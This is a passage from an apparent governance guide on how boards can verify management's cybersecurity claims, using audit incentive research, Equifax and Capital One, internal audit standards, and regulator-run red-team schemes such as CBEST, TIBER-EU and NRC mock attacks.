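The colleges also measured emissions at some plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate its audits were. Auditors reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates (smoke and dust), while the colleges found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Since they reported about 85% of readings as compliant, at least a third of those reports were false.

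Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. By the same arithmetic, the minimum share of false readings among those reported as compliant fell to about one in twelve. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors moving into the new system can't explain the result.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which all four researchers belong, reports this as a 28% drop. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest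 plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them were responsible for the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor can collect a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins business even with backchecks. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that change, but its start date was not random.

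The researchers tentatively estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 a plant and the benefits at $7,300. According to J-PAL, the regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, with software picking the auditors so that officials have no say either.

### What the trial means for security

The arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the audited party hires the auditor, is the normal one. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market without it. Security largely follows the same pattern. Companies engage their own assessors under US Federal Trade Commission orders, and AI developers choose their own auditors. The low prices also have a parallel in vendors who promise a SOC 2 report within hours. The most useful result for a board is that the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their terms changed. Directors probably gain more from changing who chooses, pays and checks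 their current firm than from searching for one of unusual integrity.

Backchecks would work for any security claim that two people can measure separately. A second reviewer can pull the same patch records or account list a week later, and any large difference needs explaining. Backchecks work much less well for the claim that a particular attacker would fail, because two honest red teams can start from the same laptop and get different results.

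Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the sample plants in the year before the trial. The plants that cut their pollution were the ones most likely to face such penalties. A board can also penalize executives by withholding bonuses or replacing them, but if it never does, accurate reports may have as little effect as the warnings about staff access had at Twitter.

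A single board can't run a central fund or assign auditors across an industry, but it can choose at random among three qualified firms, fix the fee before any work starts, and pay a second firm to repeat a fifth of the first firm's checks unannounced. The drawbacks are that every new firm has to learn the network, and every firm that holds a map of it is another place an attacker could steal it from. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which seems right for security.

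Directors can also use the researchers' method for free by checking whether results bunch just inside a target. If the target for old vulnerabilities is below 5% and management reports 4.6%, 4.8% and 4.7% in successive quarters, someone may be adjusting the figure to meet the target. Bunching can be innocent, because teams often work just hard enough to meet a target, but it's a good reason to have someone recount.

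### Hard cases

A security chief who hires the tester holds all six powers, so the test cannot verify the chief's own claims to the board. It may still be an excellent check on other people's claims. The tester is independent of the engineers if the security chief wants to know whether their tickets are accurate. The tester is also independent of the chief information officer if the security chief reports separately from that officer and tests that department's servers. Boards shouldn't discourage such tests, but they should count them as their own only if a committee approves the scope and gets the report directly from the tester.

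Companies often have a law firm hire the security experts who write a report, mostly after a breach but sometimes for routine assessments. They hope this will keep the findings from people who sue them, because US law can shield communications made to obtain legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and documents prepared because a lawsuit is likely (work-product protection).

Lawyers' handling of the findings is a problem for directors. All 23 lawyers who spoke to Schwarcz and colleagues said that they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half normally told the experts not to write one. One investigator put the share of cases with a formal report below 5%. When there is a report, lawyers usually shape it. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. One lawyer said that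 assessments made before any breach were often "toned down" and that particularly negative ones never reached the client. Investigators also said that favourable findings were more likely to be written down, so a board that reads only finished reports gets an overly favourable picture.

Some lawyers thought a spoken briefing was enough, and some complained, fairly, about recommendations that were really advertising. Investigators compared the lawyers' retelling to a game of telephone. Interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers did not talk to companies' own general counsel, who might know of more reports reaching directors.

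In return, the company gets uncertain protection from legal privilege. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer breached in 2015, tried to keep its 2013 and 2014 technology audits out of the resulting lawsuit. The court held that the audits were normal business functions and that lawyers' supervision did not make them confidential. Courts have also become stricter about reports written after a breach. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarises an article by two Greenberg Traurig lawyers, who cite rulings from Capital One in 2020 to McMenamins in 2023 and advise companies to assume that privilege will not cover their communications with forensic firms. *Court Orders Production of Data Breach Forensic Report* (WSGR, 2021) describes a case in which a hacked law firm had to give its outside expert's report to a former client, although it argued that its usual security vendor had run a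 separate investigation for business purposes.

Legal privilege protects a report from outsiders. It belongs to the company, and directors act for the company, so they can generally read a privileged report without giving up the protection. An executive who says otherwise is usually mistaken. Whether the report is independent depends on whose lawyer commissioned it. If the general counsel hired the law firm and answers to the chief executive, management can still edit the findings. If a board committee hired its own counsel, who then hired the experts, the report can be both privileged and independent. The directors should still hear from the experts in person before any lawyer summarises their work.

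A firm that also sells the company consulting may not be independent. The U.S. Code bars the firm that audits a listed company's accounts from also keeping its books, designing its financial computer systems or taking over its internal audit. The company's audit committee must approve most other work by the firm in advance. A firm also cannot do the audit if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit as the firm's employee within the past year. These rules do not cover a security company that both runs and tests a client's defences.

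A firm that assesses its own work has an obvious reason to find that the work is good. A tester who hopes to sell repairs can have the opposite bias, because it gains from finding more to repair. Lawyers complained to Schwarcz and colleagues about assessments full of red warnings that they thought were meant to frighten the company into buying more services. Lawyers who defend breached companies have their own reasons to dislike such warnings, but testers who sell repairs do have an incentive to find problems.

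Directors can reasonably bar a firm from checking anything it designed, installed or runs. They can also ask to see the firm's consulting and testing fees side by side before they approve other work. A firm that earns $80,000 from a test and $2 million from running the company's monitoring centre should not measure how quickly the centre notices an intruder.

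## Audit committees, internal audit and the security chief's access to the board

Large companies usually employ internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to the directors. One advantage they have over a hired firm is that they can return to the same system every year and already know whom to ask. But they are colleagues of the people they audit, and executives help set the budget that pays their salaries. Directors largely control the arrangements that determine how much the board learns from them.

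### The three lines

Auditors usually explain their place in a company with the three-lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The first line is the managers and staff who run the business and its controls. The second is the specialists who set rules, monitor risks and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that auditors may advise managers but must not take over their decisions.

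For the unpatched billing server, the billing team and the engineers are in the first line. The security staff who wrote the thirty-day patching rule and count the overdue fixes are in the second, and an auditor who checks whether that count is right is in the third. IIA-Australia (2026) places the first two lines inside line management and only the third outside it, so a security chief can't be the board's independent verifier, even if her team spends all day testing other departments. Many security teams are in both of the first two lines, because they run firewalls and monitoring tools and also write the rules for them.

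The model is guidance, and the IIA acknowledges that many organisations have no duty to set up internal audit. The IIA's *Statements of Position*, updated in July 2026, addresses the model mainly to boards and repeats that a head of internal audit who takes on second-line work needs safeguards. At a small company, for example, one person might run both risk monitoring and audit, and would then be auditing her own work.

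The IIA also wants the three lines to share information and plans. Its paper *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals thought that none of the duties shared between the second and third lines threatened the auditors' independence. Those respondents were judging their own working arrangements, so the figure is weak evidence. Under IIA standards, heads of audit should consider relying on other people's checks, which saves money but can leave management's security claims without an independent test. If the auditors accept the security team's scan results and the scanner never reached the billing server, the audit will miss that server too. Directors can ask which tests the auditors ran themselves and which results they took from someone else.

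### How an audit handles one finding

Under the IIA's standards, the head of internal audit assesses the company's strategy and risks at least once a year and uses the assessment to choose that year's audits. Under the IIA's *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025), auditors then assess the risks of each audit, set its scope and choose criteria to judge against. For an audit of patching, the obvious criterion is the company's own deadline for fixing critical flaws, such as one month.

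The auditor takes a list of servers from outside the security team, perhaps one built from cloud bills and purchase records, and compares it with the scanner's list. She then picks some servers and reads their update records. She finds that the billing server has a flaw that has been open for seventy days, and that the manager who signed the exception for it didn't know about the route to customer data.

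An internal auditor normally records the rule, what she found, why it happened and what could follow. Directors should read the cause first, because one cause may explain many problems. For example, if nobody asks what a server can reach before exempting it from patching, that may explain a hundred unpatched servers.

Auditors then usually rate the finding, often as low, medium or high, by how likely it is to cause harm and how much. At many companies the audit committee gets the high-rated findings in full and only a count of the rest, so managers who accept every fact in a finding still have a reason to argue for a lower rating. An auditor with no security background may agree to rate a finding about an invoicing system as medium. A committee can ask for a list of ratings that changed between the draft and final reports, with the reason for each change.

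Under IIA standards, auditors work with management on recommendations or action plans and keep communicating with the responsible staff after the audit closes. Each action should have a named owner and a date. An owner's report that an action is done is another security claim, so an auditor has to retest the control before anyone can rely on it. The most useful page in an audit committee's papers may be a list of overdue findings that shows how many times each deadline has moved, and whether an auditor or the manager closed the findings no longer on the list.

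### The 2026 cybersecurity requirement

Until recently, two internal audit departments could both report that they had "audited cybersecurity" after doing very different work. The IIA's *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* (2025), which took effect on 5 February 2026, sets a minimum by requiring auditors to assess seventeen items or record why an item does not apply.

| Area | What auditors must assess |
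|---|---|
| Governance (4 items) | A strategy on which the board reviews progress and resources; policies; roles, and the skills of the people in them; discussion of threats across departments and with suppliers |
| Risk management (6 items) | How the company identifies and reduces threats; coverage of the whole organisation; a named person or team who monitors and reports; quick escalation of unacceptable risks; staff awareness and management's review of control failures; a tested plan for incidents |
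| Controls (7 items) | Periodic evaluation of the company's and its suppliers' controls; training; monitoring of new threats; security throughout the life of equipment and software; patching, access and encryption; network defences; security of email, browsers, cloud services and file sharing |

These rules are mandatory for assurance work and recommended for advisory work. Outside reviewers of an audit department will check whether it complied, and the IIA's standards already require heads of audit to give the board the results of quality reviews.

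The new rules do not, however, require anyone to audit security, as Benito Ybarra, the IIA executive in charge of standards, stressed in the IIA's *The Institute of Internal Auditors Releases the Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* (2025). The rules apply when security is in the audit plan, when auditors find a security risk during other work, or when someone such as the board requests an audit. A department can therefore comply without examining security if it never plans a security audit and never looks closely enough to find a security risk. The audit committee can close this gap by requesting a security audit.

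Auditors may also leave items out if they document a reason, such as covering security topics in rotation or judging the risk minor in that audit. Directors can ask to see the exclusions, which takes a few minutes and reveals much about the audit's scope.

The limited depth of the required work is a bigger problem. The IIA describes it as an assessment of design and implementation, and for most items auditors check whether the company has established a process. This supports claims that a policy exists and that a control is well designed, but gives much less support to a claim that staff patched the servers between January and June. Auditors must check that someone periodically evaluates the controls, but the list doesn't require them to pull the update records themselves. The IIA also focuses on defences against outsiders. The list includes user access, but an AI developer mainly worried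 about an engineer copying model weights would need its auditors to go well beyond the list.

Even so, meeting the minimum would be an improvement for many companies. The IIA's *A New Tool to Monitor Established Risks* (2025) reproduces a 2024 survey by the consulting firm Jefferson Wells, in which 49% of companies used internal audit to assess the security of their main backups, 47% to review their ransomware response plan and 43% to evaluate security training. Fewer used it to check how suppliers would communicate during an attack (32%) or what outside help the company would call on (27%).

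### Equifax, 2015–17

Good audit work is wasted if nobody follows up on it. Equifax, a US credit bureau, holds financial records on most American adults. *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*, a 2019 staff report from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the company's failures.

In 2015 Equifax's auditors examined how the company patched its systems and found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities that staff had not fixed, over 1,000 of them on systems that outsiders could reach. Equifax had no complete inventory of its equipment and relied on an honour system for patching. It never carried out a follow-up audit, and several of the problems remained two years later. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a widely used piece of web software, released a fix for a serious flaw. Attackers got in that May through a copy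 that Equifax had not patched, and took personal data on more than 145 million people. The chief information officer at the time told Senate staff that responsibility for patching sat six levels below him.

The auditors had done the difficult part by counting old vulnerabilities instead of relying on management's assurances. A retest in 2016 could have shown that the company still lacked an inventory, though it could not have found the Struts flaw, which nobody had yet published. Without an inventory, staff had no reliable way to find every copy of Struts when the warning came. Repeating the count would have cost little, and a committee needs no technical knowledge to ask for the same number a year later.

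### Capital One, 2015–20

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, found in its *Consent Order* (2020) that auditors at Capital One missed some problems and played down others, and that the directors failed to act on some of those the auditors raised. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The OCC found that Capital One began moving its systems to the cloud around 2015 without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks. Internal audit missed numerous weaknesses in the cloud systems and did not effectively report those it found to the audit committee. The board failed to hold management to account for some of the concerns that the auditors did raise. In the 2019 breach, an intruder reached credit card applications, about 144,700 Social Security numbers and about 80,000 linked bank account numbers, according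 to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. The OCC (2020) fined the bank $80 million, citing its poor risk assessment and its slowness in correcting the problems.

Directors elsewhere can borrow from the remedies. The OCC ordered the bank to:

- have internal audit validate whether management's inventory of technology was complete and accurate;
- compare everything internal audit covered with the problems the OCC's examiners had found, to see what the auditors had been missing;
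- report late and ineffective repairs to the audit committee in enough detail for directors to make informed decisions;
- make managers explain why they had not dealt with key cloud risks in time.

The inventory check addresses the billing server problem directly. The OCC also required the directors to verify that managers had finished the repairs and that the repairs worked. It later released Capital One from the order.

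The order contains only conclusions, so an outsider can't tell how serious the auditors' omissions were or how plainly they had warned the directors. Still, regulators rarely publish findings against both a board and its auditors. Capital One had internal auditors, an audit committee and a reporting line between them, but these did not make the directors act.

### Which directors should oversee security

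The choice between the audit committee, a separate technology or risk committee and the full board affects who hears the auditors' findings.

| Arrangement | What it helps with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | Already receives internal audit's reports, and at a listed company can hire advisers at the company's expense | Accounts fill the agenda, and members are often finance specialists |
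| Technology or risk committee | Has time for detail and can recruit members who know the subject | Audit findings may go to a different committee; needs its charter to let it hire advisers |
| Full board | Every director hears the same account and can link it to strategy | Security gets a short slot, and nobody feels responsible for chasing old findings |

In NACD's 2025 surveys, 40% of public-company directors and 49% of private-company directors said improving how they assign security oversight to committees was very or extremely important. NACD advises boards to write each committee's duties into its charter, check for gaps and overlaps, and make sure the full board also gets regular updates.

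The audit committee is the best starting point for verifying management's security claims because it already oversees auditors. A company whose business depends on technology may also need a separate technology committee to discuss strategy and spending. In that case, the head of internal audit should send every security finding to both committees, and one director should sit on both. Otherwise the technology committee may consider a new security programme without learning that auditors found the last one half finished.

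### The security chief and the directors

A security chief who presents at board meetings usually does so with the chief executive in the room, using slides that other executives have read. Directors can judge whether she knows her subject but cannot easily learn what she left out.

NACD recommends regular one-to-one briefings with the security chief, and direct, unfiltered reporting from the security chief and the general counsel on the main risks. Private sessions work best as a fixed item after every committee meeting, even when there is nothing to discuss, because if the security chief has to request one, the request alerts her boss. Directors can ask specific questions, such as what she removed from the paper, what money she requested and did not get, and which risk she would be least willing to accept if the decision were hers. These questions won't help when she is mistaken, so the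 committee also needs time alone with the head of internal audit.

A private session with directors doesn't protect a security chief's job. If the chief executive can dismiss her, she has good reason to be careful about what she tells them. A board can change this by requiring its approval, or a committee's, before management hires or dismisses a security chief, and by meeting a departing one alone. When Parag Agrawal dismissed Peiter Zatko from Twitter, the company blamed poor performance. Such a rule would have let the directors hear both accounts before Zatko left, though they might still have sided with Agrawal.

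Chief executives have a fair objection to needing the board's approval to dismiss the security chief. They answer for the whole company, and a security chief they can't easily remove may become unaccountable to anyone, since directors meet only a few times a year. But approval is a limited power, because the chief executive still proposes the dismissal and directors only have to hear the reasons. Boards should probably also approve changes to the security chief's pay and reporting line, because a chief executive who can't dismiss her could cut her bonus or move her under the chief information officer.

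### Directors' expertise and advisers

Thirty-four percent of public-company directors and 45% of private-company directors told NACD that improving the board's security expertise was very or extremely important. Among the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, 86% disclose cybersecurity as an area of expertise that the board seeks or that at least one director has. A company can be counted in that 86% just by saying that it would like such a director.

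NACD leaves open whether boards should recruit a security specialist. An expert director helps with verification mainly by knowing which evidence to request. She can also tell when an answer is evasive, which makes the board less reliant on management's assessment. But the other directors may then leave the subject to her, and security experience from ten years ago can give false confidence about cloud systems.

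A committee can get some of the same benefit from an outside adviser, whom it can replace when the company's needs change. NACD suggests using such experts to evaluate the security programme regularly and brief directors on new threats. The adviser should answer to the committee, which writes the contract and pays the fee from its own budget. The adviser could read the auditors' working papers as well as their summaries, suggest questions for the private sessions, and repeat a few of the auditors' tests each year.

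### What studies of breaches can show

It would help directors to know whether any of these arrangements reduces breaches. Researchers mostly have to work with the breaches that companies detect and disclose, and this number is the product of three others:

*reported breaches* = *break-ins* × *share noticed* × *share disclosed*

A researcher who counts reported break-ins can rank the safer of two companies as the worse one. For example, two hypothetical companies might each disclose every break-in they notice. One suffers ten a year and notices three. The other has better defences and suffers six, but it notices five, so it reports more.

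*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and Young, 2016) examined breaches reported between 2005 and 2014 and found that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one. Young committees accounted for the link, which weakened as committees became established. This well-known result is hard to interpret. New committees may have paid for better monitoring and so found break-ins they would otherwise have missed, but it is just as plausible that companies set up committees because they were already under attack. Share prices also fell less after an outside attack if the company had such a committee, so investors may value one, but that is little evidence of how many attacks it prevents.

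*The Influence of a Good Relationship between the Internal Audit and Information Security Functions on Information Security Outcomes* (Steinbart, Raschke, Gal and Dilla, 2018) examines how well the two teams work together. Organisations where they got on better reported more control weaknesses and detected more security incidents, both before and after the incidents had caused serious harm. The additional incidents caught before serious harm suggest that the extra reports come at least partly from better detection. Relations were also better where the security chief reported outside the IT department. The study can't show that better relations caused the improvement, since well-run organisations may have both good relations between teams and good security.

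Evidence on directors' technical expertise is more indirect. Ashraf, Michas and Russomanno (2020) linked IT expertise on audit committees to more reliable accounts and earlier earnings announcements, in *The Impact of Audit Committee Information Technology Expertise on the Reliability and Timeliness of Financial Reporting*. This is relevant because accounts depend on computer systems, but it does not show that experts on the board keep intruders out. NACD says its handbook's principles have been independently validated and have improved security outcomes. The principles may not be the cause, because boards that follow a handbook probably differ from other boards in many ways.

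Audit committees can better interpret a rising number of incidents by asking who noticed each one and how long the intruder had been inside. The rise may be good news if staff are finding more incidents within hours, but not if customers or the police keep finding them first.

### When internal audit falls short

An internal auditor who hopes for a management job, or whose bonus the finance chief decides, has a reason to be lenient with managers. The audit committee can limit this by approving the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of internal audit, meeting that person without other managers present, and hearing about any request that managers refused. It should also occasionally ask an outsider to repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

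Auditors' lack of skill is harder for directors to notice, because an audit by someone who doesn't understand cloud permissions can produce a report with no findings. The OCC ordered Capital One to assess its audit staff's expertise and training needs. Under the IIA's rules, a head of internal audit whose team lacks the necessary knowledge may hire an outside firm but remains responsible for the work. The committee should approve the choice of firm. After any breach, at the company or at a competitor, directors can usefully ask who on the audit team could have found the weakness that the attackers used.

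Internal audit also has limited time. If a company has two technology auditors who each work 200 days a year, and a thorough security audit takes 60 days, they can complete six a year. A company with thirty important systems would then have each one audited once every five years. The IIA requires the head of internal audit to tell the board what a shortage of resources will mean and how the company will deal with it. Directors who want a more candid answer can ask for the list of audits that did not fit into this year's plan, then decide whether to pay for more auditors, send the committee's own adviser to check the riskiest system on the list, or accept the gap.

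## Penetration tests and red teams, and who receives their findings

An internal auditor checks whether a control works the way managers describe it, while a penetration tester tries to get past it. If an auditor finds an unpatched billing server, she can report that the company broke its own thirty-day patching rule. A tester who breaks into that server can report that she reached the customer database from it in an afternoon, and a manager will find it much harder to rate that finding as medium severity.

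A director who hears only that "the test went well" doesn't know what kind of test it was, which systems the testers had management's permission to test, or who read the report first.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | Goal | Scope | Do the defenders know? | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | List known flaws automatically | Machines the scanner can reach | Yes, they usually run it | The software recognised no flaw on those machines |
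| Penetration test | Find as many weaknesses as possible in a fixed time | An agreed set of systems | Usually | These testers found no way into those systems in the time they had |
| Red team | Reach a target, such as the customer database | Much or all of the company, including its staff | Usually not | The testers missed the target because a control stopped them, staff caught them or time ran out |
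| Threat-led test | Reach several targets as the firm's likeliest attackers would | The firm's most important services and whatever supports them | No, apart from a small control group | An imitation of those attackers failed on this occasion |

In a penetration test, a person tries to exploit the flaws that a scanner would only list, to see how far an attacker could get. These tests often cover a single system in isolation. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's guide to testing financial firms, gives this as a reason to also simulate an attack on the whole organisation.

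A red team needs only one way in, so it may pass many other flaws without recording them, and it spends much of its time avoiding notice. A company whose scans still show hundreds of old flaws will usually learn more from a penetration test than from a red team. The ECB designed its red-team scheme for firms whose technology is already fairly mature.

Keeping the test secret lets a red team measure how well staff notice an attack. If the monitoring staff know when the testers are coming, they will watch their screens more carefully than usual, and directors will see better results than the company normally achieves.

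When a red team misses its target, directors should ask why. In 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested a large infrastructure organisation at the organisation's request. CISA gained lasting access to the network and moved between sites, but it reached neither of two sensitive business systems. An extra login check kept the team out of one, and the team ran out of time to carry out a workable plan for the other. A board paper saying only that the testers reached neither system would have been accurate, but directors would not have learned that a defence had stopped the team at only one of them.

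### A threat-led test, step by step

The Bank of England and the UK's other financial regulators have run a threat-led testing scheme called CBEST since 2014 for banks, insurers and the companies that operate payment systems and markets. A test takes nine to twelve months on average. TIBER-EU is the European counterpart, and the ECB uses it for the tests that EU law requires of the largest banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*.

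A CBEST test usually begins with a letter from the regulator. The firm picks a control group, a few senior people who manage the test and are the only staff who know about it. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* requires the firm to get the regulator's approval for anyone who joins or leaves the group. The group can include the security chief but not the people who watch for intruders.

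The regulator and the control group then agree on the scope. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulator names the services that matter most, such as card payments, and the control group proposes which supporting systems to include and explains why. Together they decide whether the testers should try to read each system's data, change that data or stop the system working. Because the regulator names the services, it is hard for executives to leave out an important one, though they could still omit an awkward system that supports it.

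The firm also hires an intelligence company and a testing company from an approved list, so it chooses and pays its own examiners, as the polluting plants in Gujarat once did. To offset this, testers have a duty to tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of leaving out vulnerable systems, tipping off its defenders, altering reports or pressing for a good result. Testers who report a client risk losing more than one contract, so the duty probably helps most by giving them a rule to cite when a client pressures them.

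For about ten weeks, the intelligence company studies the firm from an attacker's point of view and writes scenarios based on real attacks, considering dishonest employees and suppliers as well as outsiders. If it finds a serious weakness, it must tell the control group at once. The control group may fix the weakness but must tell the regulator, and the testers can then act as if it were still there. The regulator reviews the scenarios at a three-hour workshop and can require changes.

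The attack takes about fourteen weeks under CBEST and at least twelve under TIBER-EU. The testers work on live systems and try to capture "flags", targets such as a particular database. (At an AI developer, one flag could be a dummy file the size of the model weights.) They report progress to the control group and the regulator, usually every week. Real attackers may have months to prepare, so when the testers get stuck the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as access they would probably have gained with more time. Under CBEST the regulator has to agree to this, and the testers have to record it. Anything they reach after a leg-up gives directors evidence about the inner defences only.

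Defenders who notice the testers will treat them as real intruders. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) tells the control team to step in only when the response would hurt the business or involve outsiders, such as when staff are about to shut down critical servers or call the police.

After the attack, CBEST testers normally have two weeks to draft their report. They also assess how well the firm detected and responded to them, and the firm can't vet that assessment before the regulator receives it. TIBER-EU adds a useful cross-check by having the defenders write their own account of what they noticed at each step of the attack, with log entries to support their claims.

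The firm then drafts a repair plan, and the regulator comments on it. CBEST supervisors follow the repairs for six to twelve months or longer, but the firm itself confirms that each repair is complete, so a board still needs someone to retest them.

| | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows during the attack | Control group, both hired companies, regulator | Control team, both hired companies, the authority's test manager; the management body (roughly, the board) hears about progress and risks |
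| Who approves the scope | An executive signs, after agreement with the regulator | The management body signs and the authority validates |
| Who gets the testers' report first | Control group, which forwards it to the regulator | Control team, which passes it to the defenders and the test manager |
| What the testers write for the board | An executive summary | A short account in plain language |

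Neither scheme has a pass mark. At the end of a TIBER-EU test, the authority signs an attestation that the test followed the rules. The attestation also lists any critical functions in scope that the testers did not test. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Template* (2020), the firm's board signed instead, along with the two companies it had hired. Having the authority sign makes the attestation more independent, but it still certifies only how the test was run, and the ECB describes these tests as snapshots.

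### Who should hear from the testers

Most companies commission their own tests with no regulator involved, and how much management can influence the findings then depends on whom the testers report to.

| Testers report to | Management can delay | Management can soften | Management can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chief | The test, the report and the repairs | Any finding, because directors read only the chief's summary | The whole report |
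| Internal audit | Access for the testers, replies to draft findings | Ratings, by arguing with the auditors before the committee meets | Systems that the auditors don't know about |
| Board committee | Access and repairs | The committee's reading of the report, through a covering paper | Systems that the testers don't know about |
| Committee and regulator at once | Access and repairs, but the regulator can ask why | Very little, unless both rely on the same management summary | Technical details in the regulator's copy, and unknown systems |

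Findings from most routine tests should go to the security chief, because engineers need the details quickly and a committee that received every report would soon stop reading them. This arrangement is not suitable for tests meant to check the chief's own claims.

If internal audit oversees the testing, the findings go into the system that auditors already use to follow up on repairs, but managers can dispute the ratings as they do with any other audit finding. A committee that hires the testers itself avoids those disputes, but someone has to manage the work between its meetings. The committee's outside adviser is a better choice for this than an executive.

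Even in the regulators' schemes, the testers' report goes to the control group, which may include the security chief, before it reaches the directors or the regulator. The regulator has some protection against executives removing findings because it hears about progress during the attack, sits in on the review and can ask for every draft. Directors who see only a summary don't have this protection, so the board can end up less well informed than the regulator.

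A board can use the testers' contract to require them to send the full report to the committee's chair on the day they send it to the control group, and to present it in person. The security chief should get it the same day, to catch any mistakes the testers made and let engineers start repairs. Managers can add corrections beside a finding, leaving the testers' original words in place.

Involving a regulator may make firms more guarded. The ECB strongly encourages authorities to separate the staff who run a test from the firm's supervisors, so that firms treat the test as a chance to learn. CBEST, the British scheme, includes supervisors on the regulator's team. This probably suits verification better, because supervisors who hear the findings can insist on fixes, but a firm that fears its supervisor has more reason to steer the test towards its strongest systems.

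### What testers found at British financial firms

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests at banks, insurers, asset managers and market operators. It counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test, where a tactic is a step such as getting in, gaining more powerful access or hiding from monitoring. The figure shows that testers made headway inside firms that regulators watch closely, but without the number of failed attempts, it can't show how often the firms' defences failed.

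Most of the weaknesses were basic. Testers found unpatched or badly configured systems, weak passwords, staff who kept credentials in spreadsheets or open shared folders, and helpdesks that did little or nothing to verify callers' identities. Some firms lacked barriers between their development and live systems. Others had monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack.

Several of these weaknesses are in areas that a typical board dashboard already tracks, such as patching and multi-factor login, so testers can still break into a firm that meets its targets in those areas.

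The firms' self-assessments in the same programme were more positive. The firms rated themselves on how well they gather and use intelligence about attackers, and their scores beat their targets in every area. These scores don't contradict the testers' findings, because gathering intelligence is different from stopping an attack. But a board that saw only the scores would have had a more favourable picture than one that also read the findings.

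The Bank of England warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying cause in place. It wants firms to check that each repair works in practice, and wants risk managers and internal auditors to oversee the repairs.

### What CISA's red teams found

CISA publishes detailed accounts of some of its tests, with the agreement of the organisations involved. It chooses cases that other defenders can learn from, so the accounts can't show how common any failure is.

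In one test, called a SILENTSHIELD assessment, a CISA team got in through a known but unpatched flaw in a web server. The team later stopped hiding and worked with the defenders on what they had missed.

A case that CISA (2024) published in November matters more to directors. At an unnamed US infrastructure organisation, the red team took over a domain controller, a server that controls who can log in to what, and reached a screen from which staff operate industrial equipment. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the organisation's own security team had identified a vulnerability, but its leaders gave it low priority because they misjudged how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do.

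The staff in that case had done their job and the warning had reached the leaders, so more scanning would not have helped. The leaders misjudged the risk, and boards rarely see such judgements because they appear in reports, if at all, as approved exceptions. A red team can test part of such a judgement by showing whether an attack works and how far an attacker could get, but it can't show how often real attackers would try.

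Two tests that CISA published in August 2026 show why directors should ask how staff responded as well as whether the testers got in. SC Media's *CISA red team finds critical infrastructure vulnerabilities* reports that the testers fully compromised the network domains of a government-services organisation and a water organisation, and broke into the cloud systems of both. Only one organisation detected them. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), one security operations centre stopped the intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts and largely let the attack continue. If a company counts every alert as a detection, its board could see a healthy detection rate in both cases, so the useful measure is the time until a person acted.

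### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

US nuclear power plants have undergone a physical version of this testing for decades. The law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to evaluate each plant with a mock attack at least once every three years, and to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the result.

The procedure that applied in 2025 had two stages. In the first, inspectors walked the site, held briefings and ran tabletop drills, then wrote attack scenarios with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. In the second, a mock attack force with simulated weapons tried to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor or its spent fuel. The NRC bases the attackers on its design-basis threat, an official description of the attacker that every plant must be able to defeat. When a regulator has defined the attacker, a security chief and a board can't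 misunderstand each other about which one they mean.

Inspectors ran 33 exercises in 2025, including those at one nuclear fuel facility, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. They judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective, a failure rate of about 6%. From 2018 to 2025, they judged eight exercises ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

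The NRC rated the findings from all eight Green, its lowest grade, which means "very low" security significance. Plants had to correct the faults, but a reader who saw only the colours could not have told a lost mock battle from a minor lapse in procedure. A company's board has the same difficulty when a red team's success appears as one medium-rated finding among thirty.

Advance notice is a weakness of these exercises. Plant staff learn from the briefings that an attack is coming, and the plant fields a second security force for the exercise while its normal guards keep protecting the reactor. Safety requires this arrangement, but it means the exercise tests the defence plan with guards who expect an attack, and gives little evidence about how an ordinary night shift would respond. CBEST and TIBER-EU avoid this by not telling the defenders about the test, which is easier in a cyber test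 because it involves no armed guards.

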